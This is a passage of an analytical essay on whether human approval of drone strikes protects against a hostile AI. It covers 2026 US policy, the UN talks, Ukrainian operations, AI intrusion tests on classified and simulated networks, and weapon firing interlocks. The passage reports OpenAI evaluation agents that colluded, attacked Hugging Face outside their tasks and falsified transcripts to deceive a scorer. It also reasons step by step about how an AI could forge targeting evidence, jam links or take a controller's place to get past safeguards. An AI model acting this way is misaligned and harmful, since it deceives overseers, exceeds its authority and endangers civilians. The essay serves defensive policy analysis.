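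Oktenli writes mainly about keeping autonomous systems within their authority, and the evidence for such controls is still limited. Oktenli (2026) published a technical record for a drone with built-in trust and authority checks, but its results come from 250 simulated runs, not from a trial against a live adversary.

### Some of the evidence or all of it

Defenders of human approval can reasonably object that this argument assumes the AI controls all the evidence, which is much harder than controlling some of it. A strike may draw on video, radar, other aircraft and reports from people on the ground, and a single contradiction may be enough to make someone stop. According to Jones' dilemma, a maxim in American deception doctrine, deceiving people generally gets harder as they have more sources to confirm the truth.

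Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 90 per cent chance of controlling any one of the approver's sources. If the sources are independent, its chance of controlling all of five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, and its chance of controlling all of twenty is about 12 per cent. If all twenty arrive through one network that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of controlling, its chance of controlling them all is 90 per cent, the same as for a single source.

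The critics can answer that the AI needs to control only the sources people consult before releasing the weapon, and few people would consult twenty for an ordinary strike. It may not even need to control all of those. According to a U.S. Army deception manual, maintaining an enemy's existing belief is generally easier than changing it with false evidence. An AI that followed this advice would pick a house the staff already suspected and fabricate only the last detail, leaving most of the evidence genuine. Some of the manual's principles are, according to the manual itself, anecdotal and not formally tested, but this one is at least plausible for a staff that has spent weeks looking for a particular man.

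The need for human approval would restrict the AI, because it could easily get approval only for targets that staff already half suspected. To get approval to strike an allied headquarters, it would have to convince many people that what they knew was wrong. But with months of access to the intelligence files, it might create the suspicion itself, in steps too small for anyone to notice. Then only checks that don't depend on those files could stop it, such as a soldier near the target or a second aircraft on a separate system, and many strikes may have neither.

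## The case that fewer weapons will wait for a person

The defenders and critics of human approval both assume that a person has to approve the strike. A third position holds that fewer and fewer weapons will require this approval. A commander's good judgement and independent view of the target are no protection against a weapon that fires without his approval. If a hostile AI took over such a weapon's software or corrupted its targeting data, it would not need to deceive anyone into approving the strike.

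People who expect fewer weapons to wait for human approval disagree about whether that would be good. Some officials want fewer approvals because each one takes time and needs a working radio link. Others warn that approval will disappear in the conditions where machines are most likely to be wrong.

### Speed and jamming

The argument from speed is most convincing in defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief article on AI weapons in Ukraine, argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack can cause more deaths than letting the interceptor fire under rules written beforehand. That is hard to dispute, and Directive 3000.09 already allows for such defences.

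Speed is a weaker reason to drop human approval for an attack. A house doesn't move, so a crew that has watched it all morning can usually wait another minute for a general to approve the strike. Scharre has argued that a person could stay in the loop with little delay in many uses, because the missile steers itself and the person only has to authorise the target.

The argument from jamming is harder to answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group, wants Congress to protect human decisions over lethal force, yet it calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. If an enemy jams a drone's link, the drone can still attack if it can choose a target by itself, but not if it needs approval. The group adds that lost communications also make the case against autonomy, because nobody can recall the weapon if it picks the wrong target.

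A hostile AI makes this problem worse. If a force lets its drones attack on their own whenever they lose contact, anyone who can cut the link can also remove the need for approval. The AI would only have to cut off the operator, which may be easier than fooling him. Oktenli's rule would prevent this by making a drone give up its permission to engage when it loses contact. But an enemy could then make the drone harmless by jamming it, and an army that is losing a war may refuse to accept that.

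Americans for Responsible Innovation also points to errors that a person would catch and a machine might not. Researchers have made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting pieces of tape on it, which would fool few drivers. Software can also fail without enemy interference. The group describes how Project Maven, trained at first on imagery from the US campaign in Afghanistan, was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of the country. A weapon that doesn't need a person's approval loses this protection against crude tricks and unfamiliar places, even if the approver could not have detected a well-forged display.

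### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which its forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, which became public in June through a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The document describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the person from "in the loop", initiating actions, to "on the loop", monitoring them. The document also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

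These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they set a direction and do not instruct today's crews to stop asking for approval. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

AI could corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms, according to a less noticed passage that may matter more if the AI is hostile. In the courtyard example, this comparison might expose the false picture. Sound software would probably do it faster and more thoroughly than a tired analyst, but a hostile AI in control of that software could confirm its own forgery. Some targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which at least originate outside the military's own files.

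On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the memorandum orders an updated directive on autonomous weapons and the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An AI that forged orders would not meet that requirement, but someone would have to detect the forgery. The memorandum also calls for "rigorous oversight", but according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), it doesn't specify who would carry it out or what it would involve.

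The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to update the directive passed on 3 September. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Washington Post, says no new version was public at the end of that month. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one since.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, according to Vincent. The president can create the command under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the budget and purchasing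 powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Army has already told its staff to speed up fielding "autonomous fires" and several kinds of autonomous vehicle by the 2028 fiscal year.

The funding is less certain than the plans. The administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production as part of a special $350 billion package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that by late November Republicans saw almost no chance of passing that package.

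None of these plans states that the new drones will fire without approval. But a force that buys cheap drones in very large numbers must either train many operators or have each operator approve more strikes.

Outsiders also struggle to find out how often people approve strikes now. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, was asked whether a person always helps approve strikes. He said he didn't have "that kind of fidelity into it", according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always makes the decision. If the committee that oversees the military can't tell which of them is right, it would probably be slow to notice if people stopped approving strikes.

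### Congress and the UN talks

The fullest attempt to put human control into American law is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise an autonomous system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Testers would have to check that it works against adversaries who adapt, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses.

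Those measures would help against a hostile AI. Good records, like the shared reports Deveraux proposes, could expose a corrupted source if the AI could not rewrite them. But the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the reported text does not require a person to approve each strike. The only flat prohibition concerns the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

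Small Wars Journal reports that Senator Mark Kelly's contribution to the bill would keep people in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That description seems too strong, since the directive the bill would write into law already allows weapons that choose their own targets. A law would still be harder to undo than a directive. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi whom the journal quotes, notes that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. He also fears that the bill may preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control erodes.

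Congress had not settled the matter by late November, when leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain, with Democrats due to take over both chambers in January.

International talks have moved further from requiring a person to approve each strike. In September, diplomats in Geneva worked on draft rules for autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Adevărul reports that the United States and Russia spent about fifteen hours on the last day pressing for changes to the text. The deleted provisions included one requiring a person to verify military targets identified by AI before an attack, and another requiring the weapons to work predictably and safely.

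The treaty's review conference in November gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The conference did not open negotiations on a binding agreement. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

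About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The experts could restore the verification rule to the text only if the governments that had it removed agreed.

### The operator's job in Ukraine

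Ukraine has practical reasons to take people out of drone operations. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week to an elite Russian drone unit, and frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately by making the drones fully autonomous.

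The near-term step would save lives, but operators moved far from the front would lose the direct view of the ground that can make a lone soldier less dependent on the network.

The Cipher Brief says that full autonomy is rare and that most systems still have a person in or on the loop. These systems use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and guide the drone at the end of its flight. On this account, people still choose the targets, but jamming probably makes them choose earlier, because a person who expects to lose the link must decide before losing it and can't cancel the attack afterwards.

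The volume of targets also puts pressure on human approval. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons; people validate the targets and decide which to strike. Ukrainian officials say it filters information for human judgement and does not replace that judgement. The article raises the question of when this validation becomes nominal, with exhausted staff approving whatever the software recommends.

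Reviewing 12,000 targets a week means reviewing about one every 50 seconds, day and night, which one person could not do properly. With ten analysts always on duty, each would have more than eight minutes per target, enough for a real check. The figure of 12,000 therefore doesn't show that approval has become a formality. The Cipher Brief doesn't report how many analysts there are or what share of recommendations they reject.

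Ukraine's diplomacy is more open to limits on autonomous weapons than its weapons programme would suggest. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists the country among those that supported or would accept a protocol restricting such weapons at the November conference.

### One operator, many drones

A Reaper drone needs a crew of two. Planners who want swarms of cheap drones hope to have one person supervise many. If each drone finds one possible target in a given interval, the operator's average time to approve or reject each target is that interval divided by the number of drones.

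Suppose, for illustration, that each drone finds a possible target every five minutes and that the operator does nothing except review them. He has 60 seconds for each target with five drones, 15 seconds with twenty, and five seconds with sixty. If he needed ten minutes to reach somebody near the target and get an answer, he could not keep up with even one drone.

These averages make the system look better than it is, because targets tend to appear together. Twenty drones that reach an enemy column together may present an operator with twenty targets at once and then none for an hour. If the operator studies each one, the others must wait, and some will drive away.

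A commander can respond to this by adding operators, accepting that some drones will return without attacking, or letting an operator approve targets in groups. Returning without attacking matters little when the target is a building, but a lot when it is a rocket launcher about to fire. Directive 3000.09 permits group approval even for a semi-autonomous weapon.

An operator who spends five minutes on a column of twenty vehicles may understand it better than one who spends 15 seconds on each, so group approval isn't necessarily careless. But if an AI has disguised a refugee convoy as that column, one mistaken approval releases twenty strikes. The defenders' case against mass killing assumes that each approval releases only a little force. Group approval weakens that assumption, even though a person still makes the decision.

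The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time, and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. Both ideas are sensible, but the second needs care because operators might approve nearly everything because they are tired, the software is good, or the forgeries are convincing. Supervisors could tell these explanations apart only by checking a sample of the targets against other evidence.

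### What a person could verify in five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if Congress was notified, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group also wants developers to document, before they win a contract, how their systems fail and where forces should not use them.

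The five-second figure comes largely from research on drivers, including a laboratory study of how long people in automated cars need to grasp what is happening on the road. By the group's summary, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and their awareness keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is meant to be a low minimum. But it is too short by another standard in the same paper, which says that the difference between automatic and manual operation stops being meaningful when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003.

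The group accepts that a delay can't guarantee real oversight, and says that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Its proposal would make human approval the legal default, so that the military would have to justify each exception, and this may matter more than the five-second delay.

In five seconds an operator could probably see whether the object in the crosshairs appears to match its label and whether a bus full of people is next to it. The F-15E crew over Kosovo took about nine seconds to recognise a church and steer the bomb away, and they had only one target to think about. An operator with five seconds could not telephone anyone, ask a second aircraft to look, or wait to see who came out of the building. He could catch a machine's obvious mistake if the display was accurate, but if an AI had altered the display, he would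 be judging the target from the altered image.

The proposal also does not specify what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon then fires, an AI only needs to keep the screen looking normal until the time runs out. If the weapon holds fire, the AI still has to persuade somebody to act. The group wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests that the weapon should hold fire, but lawmakers would have to write that into the statute.

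The law would also have to specify whether the windows can overlap. Twenty drones could each wait the required five seconds at the same time, which would leave a single operator a quarter of a second per target. If the law instead guaranteed five seconds of one person's attention for every target, that person could still approve 720 strikes an hour.

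## How far an AI could get into military networks

An AI can change what a drone crew sees only if it controls a computer that supplies or displays the picture. Armed forces run many networks, and an AI that has broken into one of them may be unable to reach the rest. Critics of human approval mostly assume that the AI would control such a computer.

### Three levels of access

A hostile AI might be on the public internet, on the military networks that carry plans and target data, or in a particular weapon's control system. The table shows roughly what it could do from each.

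| Where the AI is | Forge orders | Alter displays | Deceive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Only outside official channels, for example by email or a faked phone call | Only public sources that staff consult, such as online maps and news | Yes, including contractors and soldiers' families |
| Networks that carry plans and target data | Yes, in messages and target lists | Yes, for the maps, imagery and reports that staff use | Yes, in a colleague's name or through software the staff trust |
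| A weapon's control system | Perhaps, in commands sent to the weapon itself | Yes, for the video and readings that the crew sees | Mainly through those displays |

These are upper limits. A well-run network gives each user and program access to only part of it, so an intruder on a planning network may be unable to reach the target list. Whether an AI in a weapon's control system could fire the weapon by itself depends on the interlocks.

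Armed forces generally keep their classified networks apart from the public internet. If no cable or radio link joins the two, the separation is called an air gap, and an AI on the internet would need something that crosses it, such as a software update, a technician's laptop, or a person it had deceived or recruited. Any software that got across would have trouble sending back what it found or receiving new instructions. This would particularly limit an advanced AI, which needs far more computing power than an ordinary military workstation has and so might have to rely on a simpler program working without its guidance.

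Few useful networks are completely separate, though. Staff need imagery, weather reports and software updates from outside, and an intruder might get in by the same routes. Separation also doesn't protect against an AI that the military has installed itself. The agents the Pentagon announced in June are supposed to inform commanders about targets, so they would presumably already run inside these networks.

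Encryption mainly protects the links between machines. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and an added authentication code lets the receiver detect any change. An AI that intercepted the link between a drone and its crew without having the key could block the video but couldn't insert false footage. This protection doesn't cover the computers at either end, which have to unscramble the video to use it. An AI that controlled the crew's computer could alter the video after those checks. The armed forces publish little about how they protect the links to particular weapons, so outsiders can't say how often an intruder would find a weak one.

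### The Mythos test on classified systems

Claude Mythos is an AI model from the American company Anthropic, which restricts access to it because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

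Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together under a programme for securing critical software. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but that did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider got in.

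The two accounts don't directly contradict each other. The official said only that finding a flaw quickly is different from using it quickly, not that Mythos failed to break in. Neither source is ideal, because Warner was repeating what a general had told him and the official spoke anonymously. Both accounts support the conclusion that Mythos quickly found real flaws in classified systems, which is serious in itself. Only Warner's account supports the claim that it broke into nearly all of those systems.

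NDTV Profit reported that neither the systems nor the techniques were public. No one has said whether Mythos started with a login inside the network, whether it had the software's source code, how much human experts helped it, or whether defenders were trying to stop it.

The starting point is probably the most important of these unknowns. To test a system that has no connection to the internet, testers must bring the model to the system or give the model a copy of the system. Either way, they have carried the AI past the barrier that would have kept an outsider out. Such a test can show that the software behind the barrier is weak, but not how hard the barrier is to cross.

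In *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), advisers from the security firm IANS recommend strengthening segmentation, isolation and detection now, while organisations plan longer-term upgrades. Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in to one part doesn't open the others. The advice is sensible for old military systems, which may take years to replace.

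Restricting Mythos would not remove the problem. More than a hundred security experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". The signatories had a reason to play down the danger, because they wanted the government to lift a restriction on the models. However, other models have since done well in similar tests, which supports their claim.

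### Attacks on simulated networks

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

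In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It could not finish another range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower is more like a weapon than the first range is, because industrial control systems also run physical equipment. But the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through before reaching that equipment, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would have handled the controls.

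AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon did better, finishing the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Both models beat that trend.

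Such attacks are also becoming cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, openly available models trail the leading ones by about seven months on the company network. One long attempt cost about $85 with a leading Anthropic model and $1.19 with a Chinese open model, though the cheaper attempt was not necessarily as good.

If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). On a guarded network, however, a failed attempt may alert somebody who then closes the way in, making later attempts harder. AISI's ranges were small networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and every attack began after the model had already gained a foothold. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos could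 attack a well-defended system.

There is a little evidence from defended networks. In September, the consultancy Booz Allen scored 18 American and Chinese models partly on how far each could get through one. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrative control. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, so the test may understate what they could do with it. In a separate exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their own research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed a fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, the kind of access someone forging orders would want. But they were searching their own system with permission.

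### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company although no one had told them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and was supposed to keep them apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

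Some of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

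The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and found a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some of this falsification, all of it on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but this is a real case of AI systems altering what an overseer would see, which earlier sections discussed only as a hypothetical.

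The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them as admitting that these AI analysts had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The counts are therefore estimates. According to Redwood Research, the OpenAI agents' compromise of the company's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover it.

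Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI published its own findings the same day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. How the agents' separation failed may be the more useful lesson for a military network. OpenAI had put the agents in separate compartments but let them share one service, which they used to communicate with each other. An armed force that relies on isolation would have to check every service its networks share.

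Neither the British ranges nor the Hugging Face attack involved a weapons network. Hugging Face operates online, and AISI gave its models an initial foothold. Neither case required an AI to cross an air gap, obtain military encryption keys or understand the specialised equipment inside a drone.

### The Army's shared battlefield network

The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control, a system that combines information from many separate military systems. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that it brings together more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, for tasks that include planning, tracking troops and operating drones. An intruder in such a system might find target data and the software for operating drones in one place. Axios doesn't say whether the drone application can release a weapon.

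On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo about the prototype. It called the system "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to be able to gain lasting access without detection. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, gives the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance.
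- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran outside suppliers' applications that the Army had not assessed for security.
- One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

The lack of logs would have helped a hostile AI almost as much as the open access, because investigators who suspected a false target would have had no record of who had changed it. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Soldiers were already using the prototype with live weapons that month. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) cites an article by Anduril, the lead contractor, which said that howitzer crews using the prototype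 fired "in seconds" while crews using older methods struggled with delays.

Anduril said the memo described an outdated version and that normal development had already dealt with its concerns. Palantir, Anduril's partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that suppliers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had some. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, says in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company turned on features its software already had but that were switched off in the first prototype.

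This account of a very young prototype is believable, but the public evidence for the repairs comes from the Army and its contractors. The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, also said that staff should raise such concerns in conversation, not in memos. Talking may well get faults fixed sooner, but the public knows about these faults only because a memo describing them leaked.

By August 2026 the Army was scanning each application's code before admitting it and again while it was in use. During one test, according to Axios, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. AISI's ranges lacked such defences. Some soldiers at the same exercise kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. An intruder can't edit a whiteboard, but it will still show any false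 position that a soldier copies onto it.

In June, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that the system was moving from prototypes to delivery. The Army has asked for $4 billion for it in fiscal 2027.

### What an isolated network still prevents

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, judged whether 12 American systems could survive enemy action, including cyberattack. Six could. Four could not and two could only in part, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. That is a better result than in the previous nine years, when the office found 40 of 132 systems survivable, but 12 is a small sample. In some of the latest tests, cyber testers were not allowed to examine certain networks or parts of systems, so the security of those parts is unknown. A 2018 congressional audit also found serious cyber weaknesses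 in American weapons.

A drone unit would be prudent to assume that a capable AI could take over a planning network once it had a foothold there. This is an inference from simulated company networks, a disputed test and a memo about a prototype, but all the evidence supports the same conclusion, and the models are improving quickly. There is less reason to assume that an AI could get that foothold from the internet, because nobody has publicly shown one crossing an air gap. There is the least reason to assume that it could reach a particular drone's controls and alter the live video, because it might have to break into a second system, perhaps with its own keys and unusual software, without alerting anyone on the first.

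Isolating a network still limits what an AI outside it can do. The AI can't watch how staff react to a forgery and adjust the next one, and its millions of copies don't help if none of them can reach the system. It would have to depend on people or equipment that cross the air gap, which takes time and gives the defenders something to inspect.

Isolating a drone's controls would also help if the AI had already taken over the planning network. The AI could send the crew to the wrong house with a convincing file on the man who supposedly lives there, but the drone's camera would still show the real house. The crew might notice children in the yard, as the F-15E crew over Kosovo noticed a steeple. The camera would not help them detect a false name in the file.

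## Whether a weapon can fire without the operator's consent

An AI with access to a drone's controls might be able to fire the weapon itself, without deceiving the crew. The case for human approval rests on the assumption that it could not. That assumption is safe if the operator must physically enable firing, for example by closing a switch that completes an electrical circuit. It is less safe if software relays the operator's decision as a message, because such software can often also produce a message that the operator never sent.

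### From the trigger to the weapon

In a crewed aircraft, onboard wiring connects the pilot's switches to the weapon, and computers manage much of what passes along it. MIL-STD-1760, the American standard for connecting weapons to aircraft, uses one line for data, such as commands and target coordinates, and a separate line for release consent, the signal that carries the operator's decision to fire. According to Tonex, a company that trains engineers in the standard, the weapon should accept a hazardous command, such as one to arm its warhead, only when that signal authorises it. A corrupted message on the data line is therefore not enough to arm a bomb. SAE International's *Validation Methods for MIL-STD-1760B Aircraft Station Interfaces* sets out separate checks for release consent and the data line.

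The rack that holds the bomb has its own safety interlock. Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, the interlock moves to its armed position after two distinct events, although the standard also allows a design that needs only one. It must be able to return to safe once the intent to release has ended. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) covers the fuze, the part that sets off the warhead, and gives the fuze a way to monitor whether a release was intentional. All this hardware detects an electrical signal that represents the pilot's intent, but it can't detect whether the pilot produced that signal.

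A Reaper's pilot and its missile may be on different continents, so a computer in the cockpit has to turn the trigger pull into data and a computer on the aircraft has to act on that data. The aircraft may have a separate release-consent line to the missile, but a computer acting on a message would have to switch that line on. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published the Reaper's firing circuit, so outsiders can't say what else would prevent a launch without the pilot's consent.

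Engineers could still require the pilot to physically pull a trigger. In the cockpit, a small device wired only to the trigger could add a secret code to each firing message, and a matching device on the aircraft could reject any message without the code. An intruder in the cockpit's software could then block a shot but not fire one. Some armed drones may already have a similar system.

Even a trigger that no software could imitate would not ensure that the weapon goes to the target the pilot approved. The trigger only signals consent to release, and the target data travels separately. If an AI changed that data after the pilot had checked it, the pilot's consent would be genuine, but the weapon would go to the wrong place.

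### The Pentagon's safety guide

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives designers non-binding advice on firing by remote control. The previous edition, *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, "encouraged" programme managers to apply it. Under the current edition, a programme that departs from the advice should record why and have the responsible official accept the added risk.

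Under the guide, a weapon should fire only after at least two messages, one to arm and then one to fire. Each should result from a separate action by the controller, and the two should not both originate on the drone. Every weapon should have its own identifier and ignore commands that lack it. Designers should keep power away from the firing circuits until the controller intends to fire.

The drone should obey only valid commands from its authorised controller. A command is valid if the drone can carry it out in its current mode and its preset rules allow it to. If the weapon is in a mode that doesn't permit firing, a command to fire is invalid, and the drone should refuse it, report it and fall back on a preset action. In a mode that permits firing, a command to hit a clinic may be as valid as one to hit a missile launcher.

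These rules protect well against accidents. The guide's examples include a short circuit, a false radar image and somebody touching the fire control by mistake. Suppose a stray arming signal and a stray firing signal each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a mission. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But an intruder who can send one of these commands can probably send the other, so the second step adds much less protection against an AI. If both commands pass through one computer, its capture is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. The guide tells designers to minimise such failures but does not specify how separate the two commands must be.

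The Pentagon guide's list of hazards includes a cyber take-over and a false display of the weapon's status. The guide also identifies drones taking orders from enemy operators or other autonomous systems as a concern, and calls for secure control between the drone and its controller. But the stated purpose of the arming and firing rules is to prevent inadvertent release, and most of their detail serves that purpose. They don't specify whether the trigger must be one that the control station's own software can't imitate.

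The table shows how the safeguards would fare if an AI had taken over that software. The last column is an inference from how each safeguard works, because the guide doesn't assess this case.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Protection if an AI controls the station's software |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arm and fire messages | Firing after one faulty signal or slip of the hand | Little, unless each message needs a physical switch |
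| An identifier for each weapon | A response from the wrong weapon | Little, because the station needs the identifiers to work |
| Commands only from the authorised controller | Control by outsiders, or by two stations at once | Little, because the commands come from the authorised station |
| Release-consent line on the aircraft | Arming after a corrupted data message | Little, if the drone's computer activates the line when told to |
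| Safe state after a lost link | Unsupervised action by the drone | None while the AI keeps the link working |

An AI outside the station would find most of these safeguards much harder to get past, particularly if the link were well encrypted. They are weak specifically against an intruder that has taken the controller's place.

It is also unclear whether the controller is a person, because the Department of Defense uses the term "control entity", which can mean a person or authorised software. A weapon may fire with human consent, or with the control entity's consent if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. One program might therefore perform both of the "separate actions" that arm and fire the weapon. Directive 3000.09 is worded more strictly. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive's drafters removed the word "human" before "operator" in 2023, but they defined an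 operator as a person.

The guide does bar AI from controlling the firing systems themselves. That rule won't restrain an AI that has broken in. But if designers follow it by leaving no path from the drone's AI software to the firing circuit, an intruder in that software won't have one either.

### Weapons that wait because of a setting

Some weapons could find and attack targets without a person, and wait for approval only because their owners require it. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and, by some measures, could count as autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to engage a target or abort. Tan says both the system's design and standard procedure keep the person in the loop.

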